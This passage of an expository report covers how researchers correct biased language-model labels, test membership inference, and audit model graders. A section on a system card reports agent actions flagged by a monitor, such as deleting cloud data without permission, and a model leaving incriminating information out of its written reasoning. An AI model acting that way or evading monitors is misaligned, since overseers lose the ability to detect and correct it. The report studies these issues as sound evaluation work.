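The image results show reliability without validity. With the wording fixed, the models' estimates of image quality contained little error (0.80 to 0.96 on the second measure), but their ratings barely correlated with human ones. On text, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5, and the models' estimates generally rose with the human ratings. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models judge roughly the same quality in texts as people do, though on a different scale, but may judge something else in images.

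The first threshold can miss a bias that affects every text equally. If typing errors made a model one point stricter on every text, β would change, but the spread within each rating might stay much the same. A researcher using this method should therefore also compare β between prompts.

### Was this text in the training corpus?

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the model's average surprise at the text,

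$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

which training reduces for the texts in the corpus. But a cliché-ridden article that the model has never seen can be just as unsurprising. One refinement, called Zlib, divides the surprise by the size of the text after file compression, because repetitive texts compress well. A more expensive method trains many similar models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

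Researchers usually report success as an AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random text from the corpus above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Early studies reported about 0.8, but they often took the corpus texts from before the model's training cutoff and the others from after it. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that with such a split, a classifier can also get a high AUC without using the model, just by detecting which texts are newer.

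*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed these clues by matching texts from inside and outside OLMo 2's public training corpus on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 methods reached an average AUC of 0.68, and the simple Zlib method did as well as any. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts would correctly flag only about 16% of the texts in the corpus. Leaving the texts unmatched could raise a method's AUC by as much as 0.42 or lower it by as much as 0.31.

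Some material is much easier to detect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the better methods averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 for ordinary web pages and 0.50 for academic papers. Membership inference may therefore show that a model has trained on a well-known test set, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model has trained on a single news article.

More computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models for the compute-intensive method, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Showing a small model half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, so repetition makes texts easier to detect. Testing a whole dataset at once can also help, because weak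 evidence from thousands of texts adds up, but it requires a comparable dataset that the model certainly hasn't seen.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, applied membership inference to look-ahead bias. They tried to tell which of seven models had a given date in their training period. The raw scores gave AUCs of up to 0.99, but once they put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUCs fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance. The high AUCs had come from differences between the models rather than from whether a model remembered the date. The first version of the paper, in March 2026, reported that filtering out suspect forecasts greatly improved investment returns. Roy and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

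Even perfect membership inference would not show which way a corpus leans. Estimating the political make-up of the open corpora discussed earlier required labelling hundreds of thousands of documents sampled from them. An auditor who can only test whether documents already in hand were in the training data cannot draw such a sample.

### Tracing outputs in open corpora

Where the corpus is public, researchers can search it for the source of an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training data contain 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest passages of a reply that also occur word for word in the corpus, keeps the rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because an index lists every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase as in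 a dictionary.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the reply. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code stopped the tool from ranking the true source first for longer passages. Annotation poses a more basic problem because the output "EPU=1" has no distinctive wording to look up.

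Influence functions address causes more directly by estimating how much the model's output would change if a given document had been missing from training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them by removing all sentences with a certain grammatical construction, or all those supporting a certain fact, and training a second model on the rest. This showed which outputs depended on the removed sentences, and they then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. The sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact in question. An auditor who traced a label about tariffs this way might therefore find articles that share its tone or phrasing instead of its view.

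Open corpora also let researchers test whether associations in the text predict a model's bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured whether stereotyped word pairs, such as "Italy" and "lazy", appear together more often than matching pairs, such as "Italy" and "diligent". In two small models, the preference for stereotyped sentences followed these frequencies from early in pretraining. But changing the corpus had mixed effects. In a comparison of 25 data recipes, leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both tests, while racial bias rose on one test and fell on the other.

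Ten models trained on the same data from different random starting points had similar overall bias scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. Some categories contain fewer than 100 sentence pairs, so a few changed answers can change a score a lot. But even someone who had read the entire corpus would need to test the finished model.

### Untested biases and new versions

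An audit finds only the biases somebody thought to test for. A model could pass every test that swaps party names and still miss the tabloid's loosely worded stories about tariffs. It could also treat men and women alike, and Muslims and Christians alike, but treat Muslim women differently. Published summaries of training data may suggest what to look for, but they can't list every association a model has learned.

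Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely, as does trying more prompts and models. Even if none of 300 pairs changes label, the true rate of change could still be about 1%, which matters when the construct is rare.

The results also apply only to the model version tested. An update can change how harshly a model scores, as several did in the essay-scoring audit, and it could also change how the model treats a party or a dialect. The small fixed set of texts that a researcher relabels after each update should therefore include some swapped articles.

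## How can biased outputs still yield correct estimates?

A researcher can still use a biased model to estimate what share of the 10,000 articles express policy uncertainty. The estimate depends on the model's average error, whatever its cause. A few hundred randomly drawn articles with careful human labels are enough to estimate that error and subtract it.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Even a very accurate model can make mistakes that bias a comparison. The earlier model that missed 10% of the relevant articles in the financial daily and 50% in the tabloid labels 90% of all articles correctly, but its labels still produce an eight-point gap between two papers with the same share of relevant articles.

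Ludwig and colleagues explain such gaps with a standard result about measurement error. Write the model's label as the correct label plus an error, $\hat V = V + \Delta$, and regress it on a variable W, here 1 for the tabloid and 0 for the daily. The coefficient is then

$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda,$$

where β* is the coefficient that correct labels would give and λ is the coefficient from regressing the error on W. For every 100 articles in the daily, the model raises 4 false alarms and misses 2 relevant articles, which adds 2 points to the share. In the tabloid it raises 4 false alarms and misses 10, which removes 6 points. So λ is −8 points, and because β* is zero, the whole measured gap is error.

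The formula does not include accuracy. A model that flagged 15% of the irrelevant articles and missed 40% of the relevant ones in both papers would be right only 80% of the time. But it would flag 24% of the articles in each paper and correctly find no gap, although it would understate a gap if there were one.

Errors affect the estimate differently when the label is the explanatory variable, as when a researcher asks whether articles about policy uncertainty attract more comments. The articles that the model flags then include some irrelevant ones, and the rest include some relevant ones, so the two groups differ less in comments than relevant and irrelevant articles really do. If 68% of the flagged articles and 4% of the others are relevant, the estimated difference will be only 64% of the true one, even if the errors are unrelated to comments. If they are related, perhaps because stories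 with an alarmed tone are more likely to be wrongly flagged and also attract more comments, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that uncorrected labels yield correct estimates for every research question only if the model makes no errors. They also had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts, and regressed stock returns on the labels. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship depended on the model and prompt. Without human labels, a researcher would have had no good reason to prefer one of these results.

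### The corrected share

The correct label of any article equals the model's label plus the difference between the two. The same is true of averages:

$$E[V] = E[\hat V] + E[V - \hat V].$$

The researcher can estimate the first term on the right from all N articles, because the model has labelled every one. The second term requires human labels, so the researcher estimates it from the n articles in the validation sample:

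$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(V_j - \hat V_j).$$

Suppose the model flags 30% of the 10,000 articles. The researcher draws another 300 at random from the same archive and has both the model and trained readers label them, with these results:

| | Readers: 1 | Readers: 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 1 | 19% | 9% | 28% |
| Model: 0 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
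| Total | 22% | 78% | 100% |

The model flags 28% of these articles and the readers flag 22%, so the model overstates the share by 6 percentage points. Subtracting 6 points from the original estimate of 30% gives a corrected share of 24%.

To find the standard error, note that the human label minus the model's label is −1 for 9% of the articles, +1 for 3% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The standard error is therefore

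$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.1164}{300}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points, nearly all of it from the 300 articles. The 95% interval runs from about 20% to 28%. Without the correction, the interval would run from 29.1% to 30.9%. It looks far more precise, but it excludes 24%.

The researcher could also have ignored the model and used only the 300 human labels, which give an estimate of 22% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Without the model, the researcher would need about 420 human labels to match the corrected estimate's precision, so adding the model's labels raises the effective sample size from 300 to about 420.

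A better estimate gives the model less than full weight. With weight w, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_w = 22\% + w\,(30\% - 28\%).$$

A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the correction above. The most precise choice here is about 0.62, which gives 23.2% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 300 labels are then worth about 560. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for this number from work by Broska, Howes and van Loon. For n articles with human labels and N without, it is

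$$n_0 = n \times \frac{n+N}{n + N(1-\rho^2)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the readers' (0.69 in the table). Choosing the weight this way also protects against a poor model. If the model and the readers disagreed on 20% of the articles instead of 12%, giving the model full weight could raise the standard error to 2.6 points, which is worse than not using the model.

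Several groups of researchers have developed versions of this correction. "Prediction-powered inference", which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same expression for a mean. "Design-based supervised learning", by Egami and colleagues, also relies on how the researcher sampled the labelled texts and makes no assumptions about how the model errs. Carlson and Dell (2025) treat the correct labels as missing data, building on the statistician Donald Rubin's work from the 1970s. In their version, readers label some of the N articles themselves, and each article i has its own known probability π_i of selection:

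$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat V_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(V_i - \hat V_i)\right].$$

A_i is 1 if the readers labelled the article and 0 otherwise. A labelled article that had a 1-in-50 chance of selection represents 50 articles, so its error counts 50 times. If every article has the same chance of selection, the formula reduces to the simple correction.

To correct a regression, the researcher runs it with the model's labels, regresses the model's errors on the same variables in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. For the two newspapers, the corrected gap is −8 − (−8) = 0 points. Comparing groups takes more labels than estimating a single share. With 150 labelled articles from each paper, the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,150 labels in total.

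Ludwig and colleagues tested the regression correction on 10,000 bills in the US Congress that trained annotators had already sorted into policy areas. In each trial, they drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels of only 250 for the correction, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts such as its sponsor's party. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of topic, fact, model and prompt. Most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and their 95% intervals contained the target about 95% of the time. The results were similar with only 125 labels.

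After correction, estimates from different models and prompts all have the same target, so they should differ only by chance. A researcher can still try fifty prompts and report the most favorable result, but has less to gain from doing so.

### Which articles to label

The correction depends on the quality of the validation sample. Researchers must randomly select the articles that readers label, giving every article a known, nonzero probability of selection. The sample must also come from the same population as the articles under study, and the readers must apply one codebook carefully throughout.

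Mistakes in the human labels carry over into the corrected estimate. If the readers flag 22% of the articles when they should have flagged 20% under the codebook, the corrected share will also be two points too high. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend a modest sample, labelled as carefully as the researcher can, over a large one of doubtful quality.

The researcher should also settle on a prompt before using the sample for the correction. If the researcher keeps rewriting the prompt until it fits the 300 articles, the model's errors on them will be unusually small, and the correction will be too small for the other articles. Developing the prompt on a separate set of labelled articles avoids this.

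A random sample of articles is no longer random if readers skip the ones they find difficult. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) describes a similar problem with customer ratings. Whether a customer leaves a rating depends on what the rating would be, so researchers can learn little about all customers from the average of the ratings they have, unless they make strong assumptions about the customers who didn't leave one.

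A more common mistake is to label only texts that contain certain keywords. Social scientists often do this when the texts they want are rare, because a random sample would contain so few. But every text without a keyword then has no chance of selection, and the model may make different errors on those texts. In this invented example, the researcher's keywords appear in 4,000 of the 10,000 articles:

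| | Articles | Model flags | Truly relevant | Model's net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With keywords | 4,000 | 2,400 (60%) | 1,600 (40%) | +20 points |
| Without keywords | 6,000 | 600 (10%) | 800 (13%) | −3 points |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 2,400 (24%) | +6 points |

A researcher who labels only articles that contain keywords will conclude that the model overstates the share by 20 points and lower its estimate from 30% to 10%. The true share is 24%, so this correction increases the error from 6 points to 14.

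The solution is to give promising texts a higher chance of selection without reducing any other text's chance to zero. Dell and Rambachan suggest favouring texts that the model is likely to get wrong, such as those on which several models disagree. They also suggest basing the chance of selection on how close each text is in meaning to a description of the topic, as measured by an embedding model.

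For example, suppose the researcher wants to know how many of 10,000 articles express uncertainty about fishing quotas, and the model flags 200. Readers label 150 of the flagged articles and 150 of the other 9,800. They confirm 75 of the first group, which implies 100 relevant articles among the 200. If they find one relevant article in the second group, it represents 9,800/150, or about 65. The estimate is then 165 articles, or 1.65%. The readers have seen 76 relevant articles, whereas a simple random sample of 300 would have contained about five. But a single article supplied 65 of the 165, so the estimate would have been 100 if the sample had missed it. The result is unstable because most articles had a very small chance of being selected.

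### Labels from another period or country

Sometimes the only human labels come from another decade or country. The researcher then has to assume that something about the model stayed the same, and Dell and Rambachan describe two such assumptions. Under "outcome stability", an article the model flags is as likely to be relevant in the new material as in the old. Under "measurement stability", the model's error rates are the same, so it flags the same proportion of relevant articles in both sets, and the same proportion of irrelevant ones.

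The two can give very different answers. In the 300 labelled articles, 68% of the flagged articles and 4% of the others were relevant. Suppose the model flags half the articles from a later decade. Outcome stability then implies a true share of

$$0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 36\%.$$

On the same 300 articles, the model flags 86.4% of the relevant ones and 11.5% of the irrelevant ones. If those rates still apply, the true share θ must satisfy 0.50 = 0.864θ + 0.115(1 − θ), which gives 51%.

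Dell and Rambachan consider measurement stability plausible when the thing being measured produces the signal, as burning crops produce the smoke that a satellite detects. Labelling articles seems closer to this case, because an article's content leads the model to flag it. If policy really has become more uncertain and journalists write as they did before, 51% is probably the better estimate. But if the later decade had many earthquakes and the model flags alarmed wording, neither assumption holds. Even a small random sample from the new decade would remove the need to choose between the two assumptions.

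### Estimates without human labels

The standard method for estimating error rates without human labels is a latent-class model. It treats the correct label as hidden and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. For yes-or-no labels, it needs at least three raters who do better than chance and whose errors are independent given the correct label.

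Suppose each rater is right with probability a on both kinds of article. Two independent raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 68% of articles, the formula gives an accuracy of 80%. But models often make the same mistakes, and this extra agreement makes the formula overestimate their accuracy. If two models are each 80% accurate but are both wrong on 15% of articles, they agree on 90%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 95%.

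When Zhang and Martinez applied this method to their repeated runs of models checking answers, it underestimated the error rates and greatly understated the uncertainty. None of its 42 intervals (at the 95% level) for how often a model accepted a wrong answer contained the rate calculated from human labels. In simulations with highly correlated runs, the bias was almost the same with twenty runs as with three.

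They then added a parameter for the correlation between runs, which requires at least five runs per item to estimate. On the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about 90% of the new intervals contained the human-label value. But the intervals were twelve times as wide as before, covering on average more than half the range from 0 to 100%. The method also depended on the model being good at the task. When the model accepted correct answers less often than wrong ones, or only slightly more often, the estimated share of correct answers was off by an average of 34 percentage points.

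A few human labels helped much more than the better statistical model. In the settings where the models did better than chance, labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share from 12 points to 3. These figures overstate the benefit somewhat, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to contain the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set, which a researcher could not do in advance.

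Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider the case where the errors can be related in any way. Without outside evidence about accuracy, the outputs don't narrow down the true share, however many models and prompts the researcher uses. Relevant and irrelevant articles might produce exactly the same mix of answers, in which case the outputs would look the same whether the true share was 0% or 100%. Assuming that relevant articles get at least as many positive answers as irrelevant ones doesn't help, because both could still get equally many.

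Evidence about error rates does narrow the range. Suppose earlier tests show that the model flags at least a fraction a of relevant articles and correctly leaves at least a fraction b of irrelevant ones unflagged. Let m be the share it flags in the new material and θ the true share. The relevant articles it flags cannot outnumber all the articles it flags, so aθ ≤ m. And the flagged articles can include at most all the relevant ones plus a fraction 1 − b of the rest, so m ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

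$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \le \theta \le \frac{m}{a}.$$

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 texts, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56% of the texts, including 80% of the toxic ones, and correctly left 87% of the others unflagged. The bounds on the true share were 50% and 71%, or 47% and 74% after allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow the range, because GPT-4 gave the tightest lower and upper bounds. Using only the number of models that flagged each text, and not which ones, widened the range to between 31% and 79%.

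Bounds this wide can still answer some questions. For example, if the lower bound is above 50%, most of the texts are toxic. The bounds are mainly useful when the labelled texts come from a different source from the texts being studied, and the researcher then has to argue that the model performs at least as well on the new texts. If the 1,000 labelled texts were a random sample of the texts being studied, the expert labels alone would give an estimate of 65% with a standard error of 1.5 points. Dell and Rambachan also suggest reporting how strongly the models' errors would have to depend on one another to change the study's conclusion.

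### Can the model's confidence replace the labels?

Another way to avoid human labelling is to ask the model for a confidence level with each answer and keep only the high-confidence answers. This requires the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) tested eight models on 14 constructs, including politeness, hate speech and the quality of arguments. The models scored each text from 0 to 100, and a score counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the human score.

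To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into groups B_m by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

When the models stated their confidence in words or numbers, the calibration error was between 0.34 and 0.54, meaning their confidence was typically off by 34 to 54 percentage points. Measuring confidence by the agreement between repeated runs was usually worse. The probabilities that the open-weight models assigned to the tokens of their own answers were better calibrated, with errors of about 0.2. Even GPT-5-mini, which ranked the texts most like people did, had a calibration error of 0.47.

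Wang and colleagues also ran a regression relating changes in consumer prices to whether Federal Reserve documents favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. GPT-5-nano labelled about 4,000 sentences from documents dated 2018 to 2020. The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the model's labels that had a stated confidence above 90. This is one model and a small set of documents, but there is a general reason to distrust filtering by confidence, which is that sentences with high confidence are not a random sample. Even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated, the relationship could be weaker in the sentences that are kept.

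Standard methods can recalibrate confidence with labelled examples. One of them, Platt scaling, reduced the calibration error in the study to 0.04 or less, using 1,000 examples per construct. However, it often did so by giving nearly every answer the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy, which doesn't help anyone find the doubtful answers. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling, which keeps the answers in their original order of confidence, but their results don't clearly support this preference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It was 0.13 to 0.22 after Platt scaling and about 0.25 after temperature scaling, which is the score for always giving 50% confidence.

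The proposed remedy needs no extra human labels. GPT-5-nano outputs a score for each text and its confidence in that score, say 80%. The method assigns 80% probability to that score and spreads the other 20% over the remaining scores. The researcher then trains BERT, a much smaller language model, to predict these probabilities and uses its predictions as the measure of confidence. Across nine constructs, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.23 and the Brier score from 0.38 to 0.25. This is a clear improvement, but confidence that is wrong by 23 percentage points on average is still a poor basis for discarding data.

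If the 1,000 labelled examples used for recalibration are a random sample, they can be used to correct the estimate directly. The model's confidence is then still useful for deciding which articles the readers should label. Articles the model is less confident about can be given a higher, known chance of selection. This works even if the confidence is poorly calibrated, though the selection would be less efficient.

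### Is the correction worth the effort?

One objection is that the model contributes little once the researcher has paid for human labels. This table applies the effective-sample-size formula to 300 labelled articles:

| Correlation between model and readers | Worth of 300 labels with 10,000 other articles | With unlimited other articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.69 (the example) | 560 | 570 |
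| 0.8 | 790 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 1,400 | 1,580 |
| 0.95 | 2,420 | 3,080 |

At a correlation of 0.5, millions of extra articles would help only as much as about 100 more human labels. In the moral-dilemma study described earlier, 100,000 simulated decisions added little to 10,000 human ones, which implies a correlation of only about 0.35. The potential gain is also limited when a model grades a system as capable as itself.

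The gains are larger when the model is more accurate. Even in the running example, the model saves each reader from labeling about 260 articles, or 22 hours at five minutes per article. In the tests on bills in Congress, the corrected estimates were on average closer to the target than estimates from the human labels alone, for every combination of model, prompt and question. A researcher who already needs a few hundred human labels to check the model can make the correction with almost no extra work.

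A monthly index is harder to correct. Over ten years, 300 labels amount to two or three per month, far too few to estimate each month's error. The researcher can apply the average error to every month, but this assumes that the error is constant, and it wouldn't be in the month of the earthquake. Even properly corrected averages contain some random error, which weakens the estimated relationship when the index is the explanatory variable in a regression. Carlson and Dell therefore correct the average for each period and then apply a standard adjustment for random measurement error. They used this method with yearly averages on one of Baker, Bloom and Davis's analyses.

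The correction also can't fix a bad codebook. It estimates what the readers would have found if they had labelled everything, so it carries over any conceptual mistakes in their labels, as in Halterman and Keith's protest simulation. Researchers have to show separately that the readers' labels measure the intended construct.

The correction also doesn't change the labels of individual articles. In the example, the readers rejected 9 of every 28 articles that the model flagged, or about a third. These errors no longer bias the estimated share, but they still matter to anyone who uses individual labels, such as a historian looking for articles to quote or a platform deciding which posts to remove.

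## What changes when models grade other models?

So far this report has mostly discussed models labelling text that people wrote, but AI developers also use models to score text that other models wrote. The grader and the graded model may have learned from the same documents, come from the same company or descend from the same earlier model, so they may share tendencies and mistakes.

### How a grader works

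A model grader receives a question, one or more answers and instructions, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two formats that are still common. In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Ranking ten systems takes 45 comparisons per question but only ten scores. However, scores are more likely than pairwise verdicts to shift when the grader changes.

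A third format uses a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that works like a codebook. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The grader decides which criteria a reply meets, and a program adds up the weights of those criteria, some of which are negative.

Developers use graders to compare models, to filter machine-written training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). When a grader supplies the reward, its errors affect the trained model as well as the score, because the developer trains the model towards whatever the grader overrates.

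Safety evaluators also rely on model graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor then rated each result for misaligned behaviour. It flagged serious cases, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Sol also graded how realistic the replays were, and GPT-5.4 Thinking checked Astra's reasoning for signs that it behaved well only because it expected a test.

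The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, but actual violations may have fallen by less. The monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, though most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that pushed the model to evade. As a made-up example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious violations and 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 57, a fall of 38% instead of 53%. Comparing models this way therefore requires knowing the grader's error rate for each model separately.

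The system card also reports that Astra leads Sol by 1.3 points on HealthBench. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three current lower-priced graders with human raters on a sample from HealthBench, and the graders matched the raters' majority on 70% to 80% of the criteria. Errors that favored neither model would mostly average out over so many criteria, but a slight bias towards one model could produce or hide a 1.3-point lead.

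### Do graders favour their own kind?

A grader that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the grader's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the answers fixed and changes the grader. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A grader from each family then compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Each grader was a different model from the one that had answered for its family, so none judged its own answers.

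The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points, while the other three graders gave the same answers 42.1%. Yi's answers therefore gained 7.6 points from being graded by a model from the same family, even though 49.7% looks impartial on its own. All four families showed such a gain, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a well-known leaderboard, was 1.1 points. Adding human verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items.

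Familiar wording may explain much of this. On average, graders assigned about twice the probability to the words in a related model's answer as to those in other answers, and controlling for this predictability removed 61% of the family effect. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, but one would expect such familiarity if related models learned from similar text. The exact size of the effect may not carry over to current models, because these graders were older models that chose the first answer 78% of the time, and swapping the order reversed 55% of their verdicts.

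*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

Models can favour their own answers even when they grade with a rubric whose criteria a program can check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 graders. It divided the rate at which each grader wrongly passed failed criteria in its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. This ratio was significantly above 1 for only two graders when the criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", but for eight when the grader had to say whether code would pass a test. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. A plausible reason is that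 a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when grading. GPT-5's failures may also have been on the hardest problems, though Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty.

On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of five other graders, while Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded others. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced self-preference on the checkable instructions but didn't eliminate it.

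Ancestry can be harder to see when a developer trains a model on another model's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, and then had related and unrelated models grade the students. Their score measures how far a grader's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two graders' win rates for that student. If the two graders averaged 50%, a score of 24% would mean that one gave the student 62% and the other 38%. These are the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5:

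| How the grader is related to the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The effect depends on the pair of models, and it was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The graders couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Part of the preference seems to come from style, since one score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

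### When a different kind of grader makes the same mistakes

A grader with a different design might catch what language models miss. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September 2026 with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Jev and three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) applied the same criteria to essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

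Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven collections. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Jev's training data are secret, but the Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a relative of Luna, which may explain some of the Decider's overlap with the language models.

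Some of these errors may be defensible answers. In the six collections with several raters per item, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But close calls don't fully explain the errors, because the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels in all seven collections. As with the nine-model panel, agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. Sending Jev's less confident cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

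Model graders may also agree with models' self-descriptions more than people do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 samples of their writing. Three model graders rated all the samples, and 151 people rated 300 of them. On responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts and engages, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the graders' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, in a test not corrected for multiple comparisons). If it is real, a developer who checked self-descriptions only against model graders would trust them too much.

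### What a new grader does to old results

As in the essay-scoring audit, upgrading a grader can change scores even when the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight graders on four datasets with reference verdicts. The graders were four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs. On PandaLM, a broader set, the smallest Qwen3 (78%) did as well as the largest (77%).

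The more accurate graders were also less sensitive to the order of the answers, though it still affected their verdicts. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 and 15% from the newest MiniMax. Repeated votes didn't help much. With five votes instead of one, the smallest Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Similar accuracy doesn't make two graders interchangeable, because they can be wrong about different answers. And a more accurate grader changes scores too. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, an imperfect grader overstates weak systems and understates strong ones, for the same reason that a 90% accurate model earlier turned a true share of 20% into 26%. With such a grader, a system that answers 95% of questions correctly will score

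$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 86\%.$$

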